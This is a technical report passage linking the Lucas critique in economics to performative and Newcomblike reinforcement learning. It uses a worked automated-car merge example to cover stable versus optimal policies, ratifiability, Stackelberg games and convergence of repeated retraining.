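Economists faced the commuters' problem decades before robust reinforcement learning existed. By the 1970s they routinely used large statistical models to compare government policies, estimating the models from data on how firms and households had behaved under earlier policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such models could not show what a new policy would do, because firms and households would adapt to it. His argument became known as the Lucas critique. The government corresponds to the agent, the economy to its environment, and the estimated model to the transition kernel that the agent plans with.

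### The argument

The models that Lucas attacked have the form

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ contains the government's settings, such as tax rates, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\theta$ is a list of estimated coefficients. To compare policies, an economist fed different future paths of $x$ into $F$ and kept $\theta$ the same. Lucas's objection has two premises and a conclusion:

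1. The coefficients in $\theta$ describe the decision rules of people who are doing the best they can for themselves.
2. The best decision rule depends on how the things people need to forecast behave, and government policy is one of them.
3. Therefore, a change in policy changes $\theta$.

Lucas argued that the true $\theta$ would be different after the policy change. His argument doesn't depend on estimation error, since he was willing to suppose that economists knew the true $\theta$ before the change.

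Lucas claimed little originality. He found the argument implicit in work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and, earlier, Frank Knight. He also noted that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, who had helped create the theory he was criticising, had anticipated most of it.

### Why more data does not help

Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, give a version with a single coefficient. Suppose people act on the policy they expect next period, and policy tends to persist:

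$$y_{t+1}=\gamma\,\mathbb E_t[x_{t+1}]+\varepsilon_{t+1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\lambda x_t+v_{t+1}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight people give to expected policy, $\lambda$ is the share of this period's setting that carries over to the next, and $v$ is a random shock to policy. People who know the government's rule expect $\lambda x_t$, so

$$y_{t+1}=\lambda\gamma\,x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

An economist who regresses $y$ on the previous period's $x$ therefore estimates the product $\lambda\gamma$, which combines people's behaviour with the government's.

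With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the data might give an interval of 0.85 to 0.95 for this coefficient, which contains the true value of 0.9. If the government then switches to short-lived measures with $\lambda=0.5$, and people understand the change, the true coefficient becomes 0.5. A robust planner that used the interval as its uncertainty set would lose its guarantee because its own decision moved the coefficient outside the set.

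More data from the same policy would only narrow the interval around the old value, as a longer pilot would at the merge. Data from a different policy would be more useful. A period with $\lambda=0.7$ would have a coefficient of 0.7, which would show that the coefficient changes with the policy.

### Tax credits and inflation

Lucas's main numerical example is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such measures by assuming that firms see every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy while it lasts.

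Let $a$ be the probability that the credit appears next year if it is now off, and $b$ the probability that it continues if it is now on. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on raises the amount of capital that firms want in proportion to

$$1+r+(a-b)(1-\delta)$$

where $r=0.14$ is the annual cost of capital and $\delta=0.15$ is the share of equipment that wears out each year. A high $b$ weakens the effect because firms can wait and still get the credit next year. A high $a$ strengthens it because firms have been holding back purchases in the hope of a credit.

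| What firms expect of the credit | $a$ | $b$ | Effect | Multiple of the standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, but permanent once offered | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Offered often, but always brief | 1 | 0 | 1.99 | About 7 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0.2 | 0 | 1.31 | About 4.5 |

Hall and Jorgenson's method corresponds to the top row. Lucas considered the bottom row more realistic, though he expected a somewhat smaller multiple if the model included realistic investment delays. A designer who allowed only for sampling error would probably not include an effect 4.5 times the estimate.

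His other well-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The large models implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. In *Lucas Critique*, Ljungqvist (2018) calls this inference a classic example of the fallacy.

In Lucas's model, a supplier sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. When its price rises, it can't tell whether its product has become more valuable or all prices have gone up, so it produces somewhat more. Output therefore exceeds its trend only when inflation is higher than suppliers expected:

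$$\text{output}_t=\text{trend}_t+k\,(\pi_t-\pi^e_t)$$

where $\pi_t$ is inflation and $\pi^e_t$ is expected inflation. Suppose $k=0.5$ and inflation has averaged 2%. In the data, output is 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation, and this relationship looks stable. But if the government holds inflation at 4%, suppliers come to expect 4% and output returns to trend. The slope $k$ depends on policy too. If inflation becomes more erratic, suppliers attribute more of any price rise to inflation and increase production by less.

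### Random and systematic drift

Lucas accepted that the large models forecast well over short periods. He thought they did so because forecasters didn't really treat $\theta$ as fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and adjusted the intercepts when recent errors all went in the same direction. He compared this practice to a method by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which the coefficients follow a random walk:

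$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\xi_{t+1}$$

where $\xi$ is a random shock. The best forecast then gives old data little weight, as do the sliding windows used with variation budgets. It can be accurate for the next few quarters because $\theta$ doesn't move far in that time. Over longer periods the shocks accumulate without limit, so accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the long-run effects of a policy.

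Some changes in $\theta$, such as those due to new technology, may well be random in this sense. But Lucas argued that others are systematic, because people adapt to policy. This report calls the random changes drift and the systematic ones responses. A forecaster can track both in the same way, because a short-term forecast requires only the current value of $\theta$. To compare policies, however, an economist needs the value $\theta$ would take under each one, and recent data reflect only the policy in force. A government that keeps re-estimating $\theta$ and choosing the best policy for it may eventually settle on a policy that is optimal in the environment it produces, which machine-learning researchers call performatively stable.

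Lucas also argued that planners cannot count on people adapting slowly enough for tracking to work. Households that know an income tax surcharge is temporary will largely keep up their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps immediately. A limit on the rate of drift estimated from calmer years would exclude that jump. Even slow responses matter if the planner cares about the long run. Estimated Phillips curves roughly predicted the first phase of that period's inflation, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

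### Policy changes that people already expect

The critique had a large effect on economics. Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, wrote that academic macroeconomists considered the conventional methods discredited. He accepted the critique in principle but thought its supporters exaggerated its importance. According to the *Editors' Summary* (1982) in Brookings Papers on Economic Activity, he regarded permanent changes of rule as rare and doubted that the public would believe announcements of them. Policy in a democracy results from bargaining among many people, and a government that gains by announcing a rule may later gain by breaking it. Policymakers also change their behaviour gradually as they learn. Sims therefore expected the economy's response to policy to change gradually too, and called the critique "a cautionary footnote". In *Monetary Policy Models*, Sims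 (2007) recalled that many economists had taken it to mean that choosing policy from month to month was trivial or irrelevant.

Marcellino and Salmon describe a further argument by Sims. Rational people know that policy can change, so they already have a probability distribution over what the government might do. A new tax rate is a draw from that distribution, and people who have planned for it have no reason to adopt a new decision rule.

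This reply helps a planner only if the planner's model includes the rule people follow. The value of $q$ can rise even when nobody changes their rule, as with the drivers who remember whether they have seen the car wait. A model that contains only the old value then fails.

Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon raised the same objection to Lucas's preferred remedy, comparing fixed policy rules. The comparison assumes that people expect the current rule to last forever, even though the government is considering a change. Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, responds by distinguishing what would be happening if a different rule had always been in force from what will happen if the rule changes now.

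In Grossman's example, a higher current cost discourages students from starting an engineering degree, while a higher expected future cost encourages them to start now. Suppose each unit of current cost lowers enrolment by 1 and each unit of expected future cost raises it by 0.8. If the cost had always been one unit higher, enrolment would be 0.2 lower. But if the cost rises by one unit today and students expect only half of the increase to last, enrolment falls by 0.6. A designer who updates a deployed agent needs to know the effect of changing the rule now, which depends on how long people expect the new policy to last.

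### How large the effect is in data

Even if coefficients respond to policy, they may change too little to matter. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which people look ahead and the US central bank changes its interest-rate rule about as much as historical estimates suggest. He fitted a standard model without explicit expectations to each 240-quarter simulation and tested whether its coefficients changed when the rule did.

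The simulated policy shifts changed the coefficients, but the median detection rate was only 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. The changes were also small in economic terms. For example, the sum of the coefficients on past inflation, which measures how persistent inflation is, varied by at most 0.18 between rules. The results depended strongly on how sensitive spending is to interest rates. Rudebusch notes that John Taylor also found modest effects in a 1989 simulation, while Jesper Lindé found significant shifts in a 2001 simulation.

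Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argue that the usual test is too weak. It assumes that random errors have the same variance before and after a policy change, but the change can alter that variance as well as the coefficients. In their simulations, the usual test detected a change in the inflation equation in 9% of samples, and a corrected test detected it in 45%. For output, the rates were 3% and 17%. On US data from 1960 to 2005, the corrected test found breaks that the usual one missed. The estimated break dates are 1980 for the interest-rate rule, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output.

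That order fits a response to the central bank's new policy, although the timing alone does not exclude other causes. The two studies also simulated different policy changes. Estimates of the central bank's early rule often imply such a weak reaction to inflation that the economy may have no single stable path. Rudebusch strengthened that reaction to keep his simulations stable, while Lubik and Surico centred their experiment on the weak early rule. When they simulated a change between two rules that both keep inflation under control, the corrected test detected it in only 23% of samples for inflation. The evidence therefore suggests that moderate policy changes cause small responses and drastic ones can cause large responses. Containment depends on the size of the response relative to the width of the uncertainty set, and a response can fall outside a narrow set even if no statistical test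 would detect it in the available data.

### When the people are the robust planners

Marcellino and Salmon also consider what happens if people themselves plan for the worst case. Suppose a firm doesn't know the government's rule and allows for a set $D$ of departures from a reference model $M$. It chooses the decision rule $K$ that solves

$$\min_K\ \sup_{\Delta\in D}\ R(K,M+\Delta)$$

where $R$ is the firm's expected loss. This is the robust agent's problem with the roles exchanged, because here the government's policy is the uncertain environment. The solution is a single fixed rule. If the government moves to another policy inside $D$, the firm has no reason to change $K$, so a model estimated from its past behaviour remains valid.

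They give a simpler example from control engineering. A decision-maker calculates the constant setting that should hold some quantity at a target. If a policy change makes the quantity decay twice as fast, the old setting holds it at half the target. A rule that also reacts to the accumulated past error, as a car's cruise control does on a hill, reaches the target under either policy without being changed.

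Marcellino and Salmon concede that the Lucas critique still applies if the government chooses a policy outside people's uncertainty sets. A planner that relies on their argument must therefore assume that its policy lies inside those sets, which it usually can't observe.

The argument also requires people to keep their uncertainty sets wide after they have seen the new policy. Suppose a driver gains 1 by cutting in when the car waits and loses 1 when the car contests the gap. He thinks the probability that the car waits is between 0.4 and 1. His worst-case gain from cutting in is $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, so he stays back. An update then makes the car always wait. His range already includes a probability of 1, so at first he does nothing differently. After watching the car for a month, he narrows the range to between 0.9 and 1. His worst-case gain is now 0.8, so he starts cutting in. Robust planning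 by other drivers can therefore delay their response to a new policy without preventing it.

### Modelling what stays the same

Lucas proposed to replace the fixed coefficients with a function of the policy:

$$x_t=G(y_t,\lambda,\eta_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=F\big(y_t,x_t,\theta(\lambda),\varepsilon_t\big)$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for all the parameters of the government's rule and $\eta_t$ is a random disturbance to policy. The economist's task is to estimate the function $\theta(\lambda)$. One way is to look for structural parameters, which keep their values when policy changes. Preferences and production technology are the usual candidates.

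In the one-coefficient example, $\theta(\lambda)=\gamma\lambda$ and $\gamma$ is structural. The economist can estimate $\lambda=0.9$ from the government's past settings. Dividing the interval of 0.85 to 0.95 by 0.9 puts $\gamma$ between about 0.94 and 1.06. For a new policy with $\lambda=0.5$, the coefficient should lie between 0.47 and 0.53, a range that contains the true value of 0.5. More data would now help, because it would narrow the interval for $\gamma$, which the policy change does not affect.

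In one real case, Swedish firms could for more than fifteen years put part of their profits into a special account instead of paying tax on it, and the government released the money for investment during recessions. Firms knew how the scheme worked, so John Taylor could model how it affected their decisions and calculate what they would have done without it. According to the *Brookings Papers* summary, he concluded that investment would have followed the business cycle substantially more closely. When the scheme became a permanent subsidy in the 1970s, investment did become more cyclical.

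The method works only if people understand the new policy. Lucas thought economists could hope to predict responses to openly discussed rules but not to a series of unexplained decisions. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". A designer who announces an update makes commuters' response easier to model, though they may also start to exploit the car sooner.

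Parameters that look structural may also change. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado examined models that economists built from explicit assumptions about preferences and technology to meet Lucas's objection. Most of the models' estimated parameters drifted over time, including the share of capital in production, which suggests that the models left out or misdescribed something important. An uncertainty set around a supposedly structural parameter therefore has to allow for errors in the model's form.

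McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, avoid committing to a particular structural model. They assume that people respond only to the expected path of policy, not to the rule that produces it. Past announcements that shifted expectations can then be used to work out how people would respond to a new rule. In the one-coefficient example, after $x_t=1$, people expect next period's setting to be 0.9 under the old rule and 0.5 under the new one. Under the old rule, a credible announcement that next period's setting will be 0.4 lower than usual also leads them to expect 0.5. If the economist has measured how people respond to such announcements, she can add that effect to the old response and get the right coefficient of 0.5.

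Matching a whole future path exactly requires a different kind of policy surprise for each period ahead. McKay and Wolf had two kinds, which closely approximated several alternative interest-rate rules but not a fixed interest rate. Their method also requires responses to be proportional to the size of the policy change. It is less suitable for changes that move the economy to a new long-run state, and it fails if people infer from policy something the government knows and they don't.

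At the merge, drivers' willingness to take risks might be structural. Suppose each driver cuts in only if the probability that the car will wait meets a threshold, which varies from driver to driver. When the car waited at half its merges and contested the rest, 20% of drivers cut in, so 20% have thresholds of one half or less. When it always waits, another 30% cut in, because their thresholds are above one half. Even a designer with the right model of drivers could not have identified that 30% from data collected under the old policy, however much there was. A pilot study that used different waiting rates on different roads could have identified them, if drivers on each road had time to learn how the car behaved there.

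## Environments that depend on the agent's policy

Lucas replaced fixed coefficients with a function of the government's rule. Some reinforcement learning researchers have made the same change to the Markov decision process by letting the transition kernel and rewards depend on the agent's policy.

An ordinary kernel $P(s,a,s')$ already represents responses to actions. If the car edges forward and the driver beside it brakes, the braking is part of the next state, and its probability depends on what the car did. An environment is policy-dependent if the next-state probabilities for the same state and action change when the rest of the policy changes. For example, when the car waits at a merge, the chance that someone cuts in depends on how often it waits at other merges. No single kernel describes such an environment.

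### The timid car

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of an automated car that has to arrive quickly without collisions. Suppose it chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days presumably go better, because the reduction in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. The manufacturer then sells many cars that always drive carefully. People learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting in on them, as drivers reportedly do on real roads. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

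The trial correctly measured the effect of a careful day under a policy that was careful half the time, but it did not measure the effect of a policy that is always careful. The models Lucas criticised had a similar limitation.

At the merge, let $\theta$ be the probability that the car waits instead of taking the detour, and suppose that drivers who know the car cut in with probability

$$q(\theta)=0.2+0.4\,\theta$$

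In the pilot, drivers had no time to learn the car's habits, so $q$ was 0.2. Suppose the designers then run a longer trial in which the car waits at a random tenth of its merges. They would find $q=0.24$, so waiting would earn 0.76 per merge against 0.6 for the detour. Both this result and the robust plan based on the pilot seem to favour always waiting, but doing so would raise $q$ to 0.6. The car would then earn 0.4 per merge, less than the detour and well below its supposed floor of 0.7.

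### Stable and optimal policies

Bell and colleagues call their model a Newcomblike decision process, after Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about prediction. It has the states, actions and discount factor of a Markov decision process, but its transition function $T(s,a,\pi)$ and reward function $R(s,a,s',\pi)$ also take the whole policy as an input. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study the same kind of environment and write $P_\pi$ and $r_\pi$ for the transition kernel and rewards that result from deploying $\pi$.

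The word "performative" comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which uses it for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the basic versions of these models, a given policy always produces the same environment, however long it has been in use. The basic versions therefore describe drivers who have finished learning and omit the months they take to learn.

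Let $V(\pi',\pi)$ be the value of following $\pi'$ in the environment that $\pi$ produces. A performatively optimal policy $\pi_O$ has the highest value once the environment has responded to it:

$$V(\pi_O,\pi_O)=\max_{\pi}V(\pi,\pi)$$

A performatively stable policy $\pi_S$ is optimal in the environment that its own deployment produces:

$$V(\pi_S,\pi_S)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\pi_S)$$

In the second definition, the environment stays the same while the designer compares alternatives. At the merge, the average reward after drivers respond is

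$$\theta(0.8-0.4\theta)+0.6(1-\theta)=0.6+0.2\theta-0.4\theta^2$$

The car earns the most, 0.625, at $\theta=0.25$. The stable policy is $\theta=0.5$, where $q=0.4$. Waiting and the detour then both earn 0.6, so the car can't gain by changing its policy if drivers keep behaving the same way.

To see why the two differ, suppose the car waits slightly more often. Its average reward changes at the rate

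$$\big[(0.8-0.4\theta)-0.6\big]-0.4\theta$$

The bracket is the gain from waiting at one more merge instead of taking the detour. The last term is the loss from extra cut-ins at all the merges where the car already waits. At the stable policy only the bracket is zero, while at the optimal policy the whole expression is zero. When $\theta=0.25$, waiting earns 0.7 and the detour 0.6, so an analyst using only data from this deployment would wrongly advise the car to wait more often.

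Data from the stable policy also mislead because they never count against it. In *Performative Prediction*, a later survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. A designer can check stability using current data, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to other policies. They also distinguish learning (doing better in the present environment) from steering (moving the environment to a state where better results are possible). When $q=0.4$, every mixture of waiting and detours earns 0.6, so learning cannot improve on $\theta=0.5$. The whole gain of 0.025 at $\theta=0.25$ comes from steering drivers towards cutting in less.

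The gap depends partly on sensitivity, a bound on how far the kernel or reward moves for a given change in policy. Here $q$ moves by 0.4 for each unit of $\theta$. For prediction problems whose loss function is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to the sensitivity. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in general stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality. Their algorithm instead compares how slightly different policies perform, each in the environment it produces, and moves towards the better ones. It provably approaches the optimum if a term rewarding randomness in the policy is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response.

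### Ratifiability, Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

Philosophers had a similar idea before these models existed. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiable choices, which are choices that still look best to someone who has decided on them. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a formal definition. An act $A_i$ is ratifiable if

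$$U(A_i\mid A_i)\ \ge\ U(A_j\mid A_i)\quad\text{for every }j$$

where $U(A_j\mid A_i)$ is the expected utility of $A_j$, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have after learning that it will do $A_i$. If policies replace acts and the environment's response replaces the change in beliefs, this becomes the definition of performative stability.

Bell and colleagues apply the test state by state. They call a policy ratifiable if it takes only actions with the highest long-run reward, given the environment that the policy produces. By the Bellman equation, a policy that passes in every state is also performatively stable.

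Newcomblike decision processes are named after Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box containing \$1,000. A reliable predictor has put \$1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy, and the payoffs are smaller. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $10p$ for taking one box and $10p+5$ for taking both. Taking both is better by 5 for any given $p$, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. But the expected payoff of the policy as a whole is $5+5p$, so the ratifiable policy is the worst one available.

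In the Death in Damascus problem, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to the city where he expects the man to be. If the man stays with probability $p$, staying is worth $10(1-p)$ and fleeing is worth $10p$. The only ratifiable policy is $p=0.5$, which is also optimal. Its value is 5, while a predictable choice of either city is worth 0. If the man couldn't randomise, he would have no ratifiable choice. Neither would a car that couldn't randomise at the merge, because it would prefer the detour if drivers expected it to wait, and waiting if they didn't.

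Bell and colleagues also use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss $-10$, and the opponent draws its move from the agent's own policy. An agent that always plays rock always draws, so it averages 0. The only ratifiable policy plays each move a third of the time and averages $-3$, the lowest average any policy can get.

| Problem | Stable policy | Average reward | Optimal policy | Average reward |
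|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Wait half the time | 0.6 | Wait a quarter of the time | 0.625 |
| Newcomb's problem | Always take both boxes | 5 | Always take one box | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time | 5 | Each city half the time | 5 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Each move a third of the time | −3 | Always the same move | 0 |

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should choose ratifiable acts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the choice can't change a prediction already made. Evidential decision theorists recommend taking one box, because people who do so can expect to be richer. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) observes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and argues for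 taking both boxes in versions of the problem that someone could really set up.

A designer who deploys a policy, by contrast, chooses before drivers respond, and her choice causes their response. The Encyclopedia notes that causal decision theorists can consistently advise people to develop a disposition to take one box before they meet the predictor. For the designer, both theories therefore favour the performatively optimal policy, as long as her choice really comes first. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an exception in which the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, which no later commitment can affect.

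### What value-based learners converge to

Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the long-run reward from each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates are accurate in the limit, the final policy is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. If the final policy kept taking an inferior action, the learner would eventually estimate a higher reward for another action and switch to it.

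At the merge, the learner can therefore settle only at $\theta=0.5$. It can't stay at the optimum, $\theta=0.25$, because waiting earns 0.7 there and the detour earns 0.6, so it would start waiting more. If the learner stops exploring, only the actions it keeps taking need to have equal value. This still rules out the optimum but allows always waiting, so a car that underestimates the detour and stops trying it could earn 0.4 indefinitely.

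Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the kernel and rewards change continuously with the policy. At the merge, waiting is better than the detour at $\theta=0$ and worse at $\theta=1$, so if $q$ is continuous, the two must be equally good somewhere in between. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this kind of argument to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used it to show that a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. Mandal and colleagues prove a similar result for performatively stable policies by assuming bounded sensitivity, and show that repeated retraining converges under stronger conditions.

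A learner may not find a ratifiable policy even when one exists. Suppose the car takes the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. Then $\theta$ is either 0.1 or 0.9, never 0.5. If drivers adjust immediately, waiting earns 0.76 at $\theta=0.1$ and 0.44 at $\theta=0.9$. The car's running average for waiting rises above 0.6 when $\theta=0.1$ and falls below it when $\theta=0.9$, so the car keeps switching between the two. It spends about nine tenths of its merges at $\theta=0.1$ and earns 0.6 on average. Reducing the exploration rate towards zero doesn't make the policy converge.

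Softmax learners, whose choice probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates, can settle on a mixture. In a variant of Death in Damascus, they reliably found the ratifiable policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. However, Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an equal mixture. Learning pushes the agent away from that mixture whenever it gets close, and they proved that softmax learners almost surely never converge to it. Softmax learners also didn't settle in simulations of loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, though the researchers couldn't prove that the learners never would.

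Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the continuity assumption and lets the designer draw a policy at random for each episode, with the environment responding to the policy drawn. His algorithm always approaches a mixture that is locally stable, meaning that no small change of policy, applied across the mixture, would improve its average value if the environments stayed the same. But a very different policy might reach states that the current ones rarely visit and do better there. He gives a problem in which some mixture is exactly locally stable but every mixture falls short of full stability by at least a fixed amount.

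Bell and colleagues suggest estimating the values of whole policies instead of individual actions. If the car's designers knew that $q$ was linear in $\theta$, they would know that average reward was quadratic in $\theta$, and three long deployments would be enough to determine it. Average rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 at $\theta=0$, 0.5 and 1 put the peak at $\theta=0.25$. An agent can also plan for the worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that an agent of this kind found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem.

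### Comparison with Stackelberg games

Game theorists model commitment and response as a Stackelberg game. As *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) defines it, a leader commits to a possibly random strategy $x$, and a follower observes $x$ and picks the reply $j^*(x)$ that is best for him. The leader therefore solves

$$\max_x\ U\big(x,j^*(x)\big)$$

where $U$ is the leader's expected payoff. Perdomo and colleagues show that, when people respond in this way, the leader's solution is the performatively optimal choice. A performatively stable policy corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is best against the other's.

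The merge fits this model if 20% of drivers always cut in, 40% never do, and the remaining 40% cut in only when they expect to gain from it. Suppose these remaining drivers must change lanes early to cut in, which lowers their utility by $c$, and they gain 1 if the car waits. Each of them then cuts in when $\theta$ exceeds $c$. If $c$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across these drivers, the fraction of all drivers who cut in is $q=0.2+0.4\theta$.

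If they all have the same cost of 0.5, $q$ jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 as $\theta$ passes 0.5. The car's average reward rises towards 0.7 as $\theta$ approaches 0.5 from below, then drops to 0.5 just above it. No policy is stable unless exactly half of the indifferent drivers cut in at $\theta=0.5$. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with a similar jump, and notes that the standard solution assumes an indifferent follower will do what the leader prefers. Under that assumption, the car would choose $\theta=0.5$ and expect 0.7. A designer who is unsure of $c$ would do better to stay below that point, since $\theta=0.45$ still earns 0.69.

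*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) smooths out the jump with a softer assumption, quantal response, in which followers usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. Newcomblike decision processes go further and allow any response to the policy. Bell and colleagues consider this more realistic for drivers, who probably don't reason well about rare crashes and rely on simplified ideas of how an automated car behaves.

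The formal difference is smaller than it seems, because a modeller can often invent preferences under which a given response is optimal. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) describes performative optima as Stackelberg equilibria under "some unspecified utility function". The practical advantage of a game is that known payoffs, like Lucas's structural parameters, let the designer predict how drivers will respond to an untried value of $\theta$, if her model of them is right. Without known payoffs, she needs data from similar policies or a bound on sensitivity.

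A Stackelberg leader also needs followers who can observe its commitment. Drivers see individual merges, not $\theta$, and may need many encounters to distinguish a car that waits a quarter of the time from one that waits half the time. If they can't tell, the car gains in the short run by waiting more often than it announced, so its announcement isn't credible.

*Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) summarises a result by Tijana Zrnic and colleagues that the order of play depends on how quickly each side adapts, so the leader and follower can swap roles. If the manufacturer updates the car every night and drivers take months to change their habits, the drivers in effect move first and the car responds to them.

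## Retraining after the environment has responded

When drivers adapt to a car and its reward falls, the designers can retrain it. They deploy a policy, let drivers respond, measure the new cut-in rate, find the best policy for that rate and deploy the result. Researchers call this loop repeated retraining. Retraining a performatively stable policy on the data it produces gives the same policy back, but the loop may never reach such a policy.

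In the merge example, $q=0.2+0.4\theta$, where $\theta$ is the share of merges at which the car waits. A car that always waits faces $q=0.6$ and earns 0.4 per merge. The detour earns 0.6, so the retrained car always takes it. Drivers then cut in less often and $q$ falls to 0.2. Waiting now appears to earn 0.8, so the next version always waits, which raises $q$ back to 0.6. The car alternates between earning 0.4 and 0.6, averaging 0.5, even though each version was the best one for the drivers the designers had just measured.

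### Why a penalty makes retraining converge

Perdomo and colleagues found the standard condition for convergence in 2020 work on performative prediction. If the designer changes the model by $x$, the data move by at most $\varepsilon x$, where $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity. The best model for the new data then differs from the old one by at most $\varepsilon x\beta/m$, where $m$ is the minimum curvature of the loss function and $\beta$ is an upper bound on how fast its slope changes. If $\varepsilon\beta/m<1$, every round shrinks the distance between successive models by at least a fixed factor, so retraining converges to a single stable model.

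The merge has no curvature. For a given $q$, the average reward is a straight line in $\theta$, so the best $\theta$ jumps between 0 and 1 as $q$ crosses 0.4. Mandal and colleagues add curvature with a penalty. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the entries of $d$ add up to 10. Each retraining solves

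$$\max_{d\ge0}\ \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r_t(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)^2$$

over the occupancy measures that are possible under the current kernel $P_t$. The penalty favours spreading visits across states and actions, and the larger $\lambda$ is, the less the solution moves when the environment changes. If the merge is treated as a single state, the solution is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\tfrac12-\frac{0.02}{\lambda}\big(\theta_t-\tfrac12\big)$$

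The cycle therefore dies out if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.02. With $\lambda=0.04$, the car waits at every merge, then at 25% of them, then 62.5%, then 44%. Each retraining halves its distance from the stable policy.

The general theorem assumes that rewards and kernels move by at most $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ times the change in $d$. For $S$ states, retraining converges if

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

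With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda$ at twice this threshold, 31 retrainings are enough to bring $d$ within 0.01 of its limit.

The theorem requires a very large $\lambda$. For the one-state merge, where $\varepsilon_r$ is about 0.028, it requires $\lambda$ above 6,800, although 0.02 is enough. With two states, two actions and both sensitivities at 0.01, the threshold is about 40,700. The penalty is then at least 500,000, while the total reward cannot exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1. Retraining converges at that strength because the reward hardly affects the policy. This does no harm at the merge, because the penalty pulls $\theta$ towards 0.5, which happens to be stable. But if the detour earned 0.7, a car with the stable policy would wait at a quarter of merges and earn 0.7, while the heavily penalised car would still wait at half of them and earn 0.65.

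In experiments, much weaker penalties were enough. Mandal and colleagues used a grid world in which one agent steers towards a goal and others can override its moves by giving up a little reward. The steering agent retrains, and the others respond to each new policy. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, retraining converged when the others responded smoothly, but failed to converge when a small change in the values of their options could reverse their choice. With the smoothness fixed, retraining converged only when $\lambda$ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster.

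The designers also need data on actions they might switch to, and a car that takes the detour collects no data about $q$. Mandal and colleagues' result for finite data therefore assumes that the deployed policy already visits every state and action that the next policy will use.

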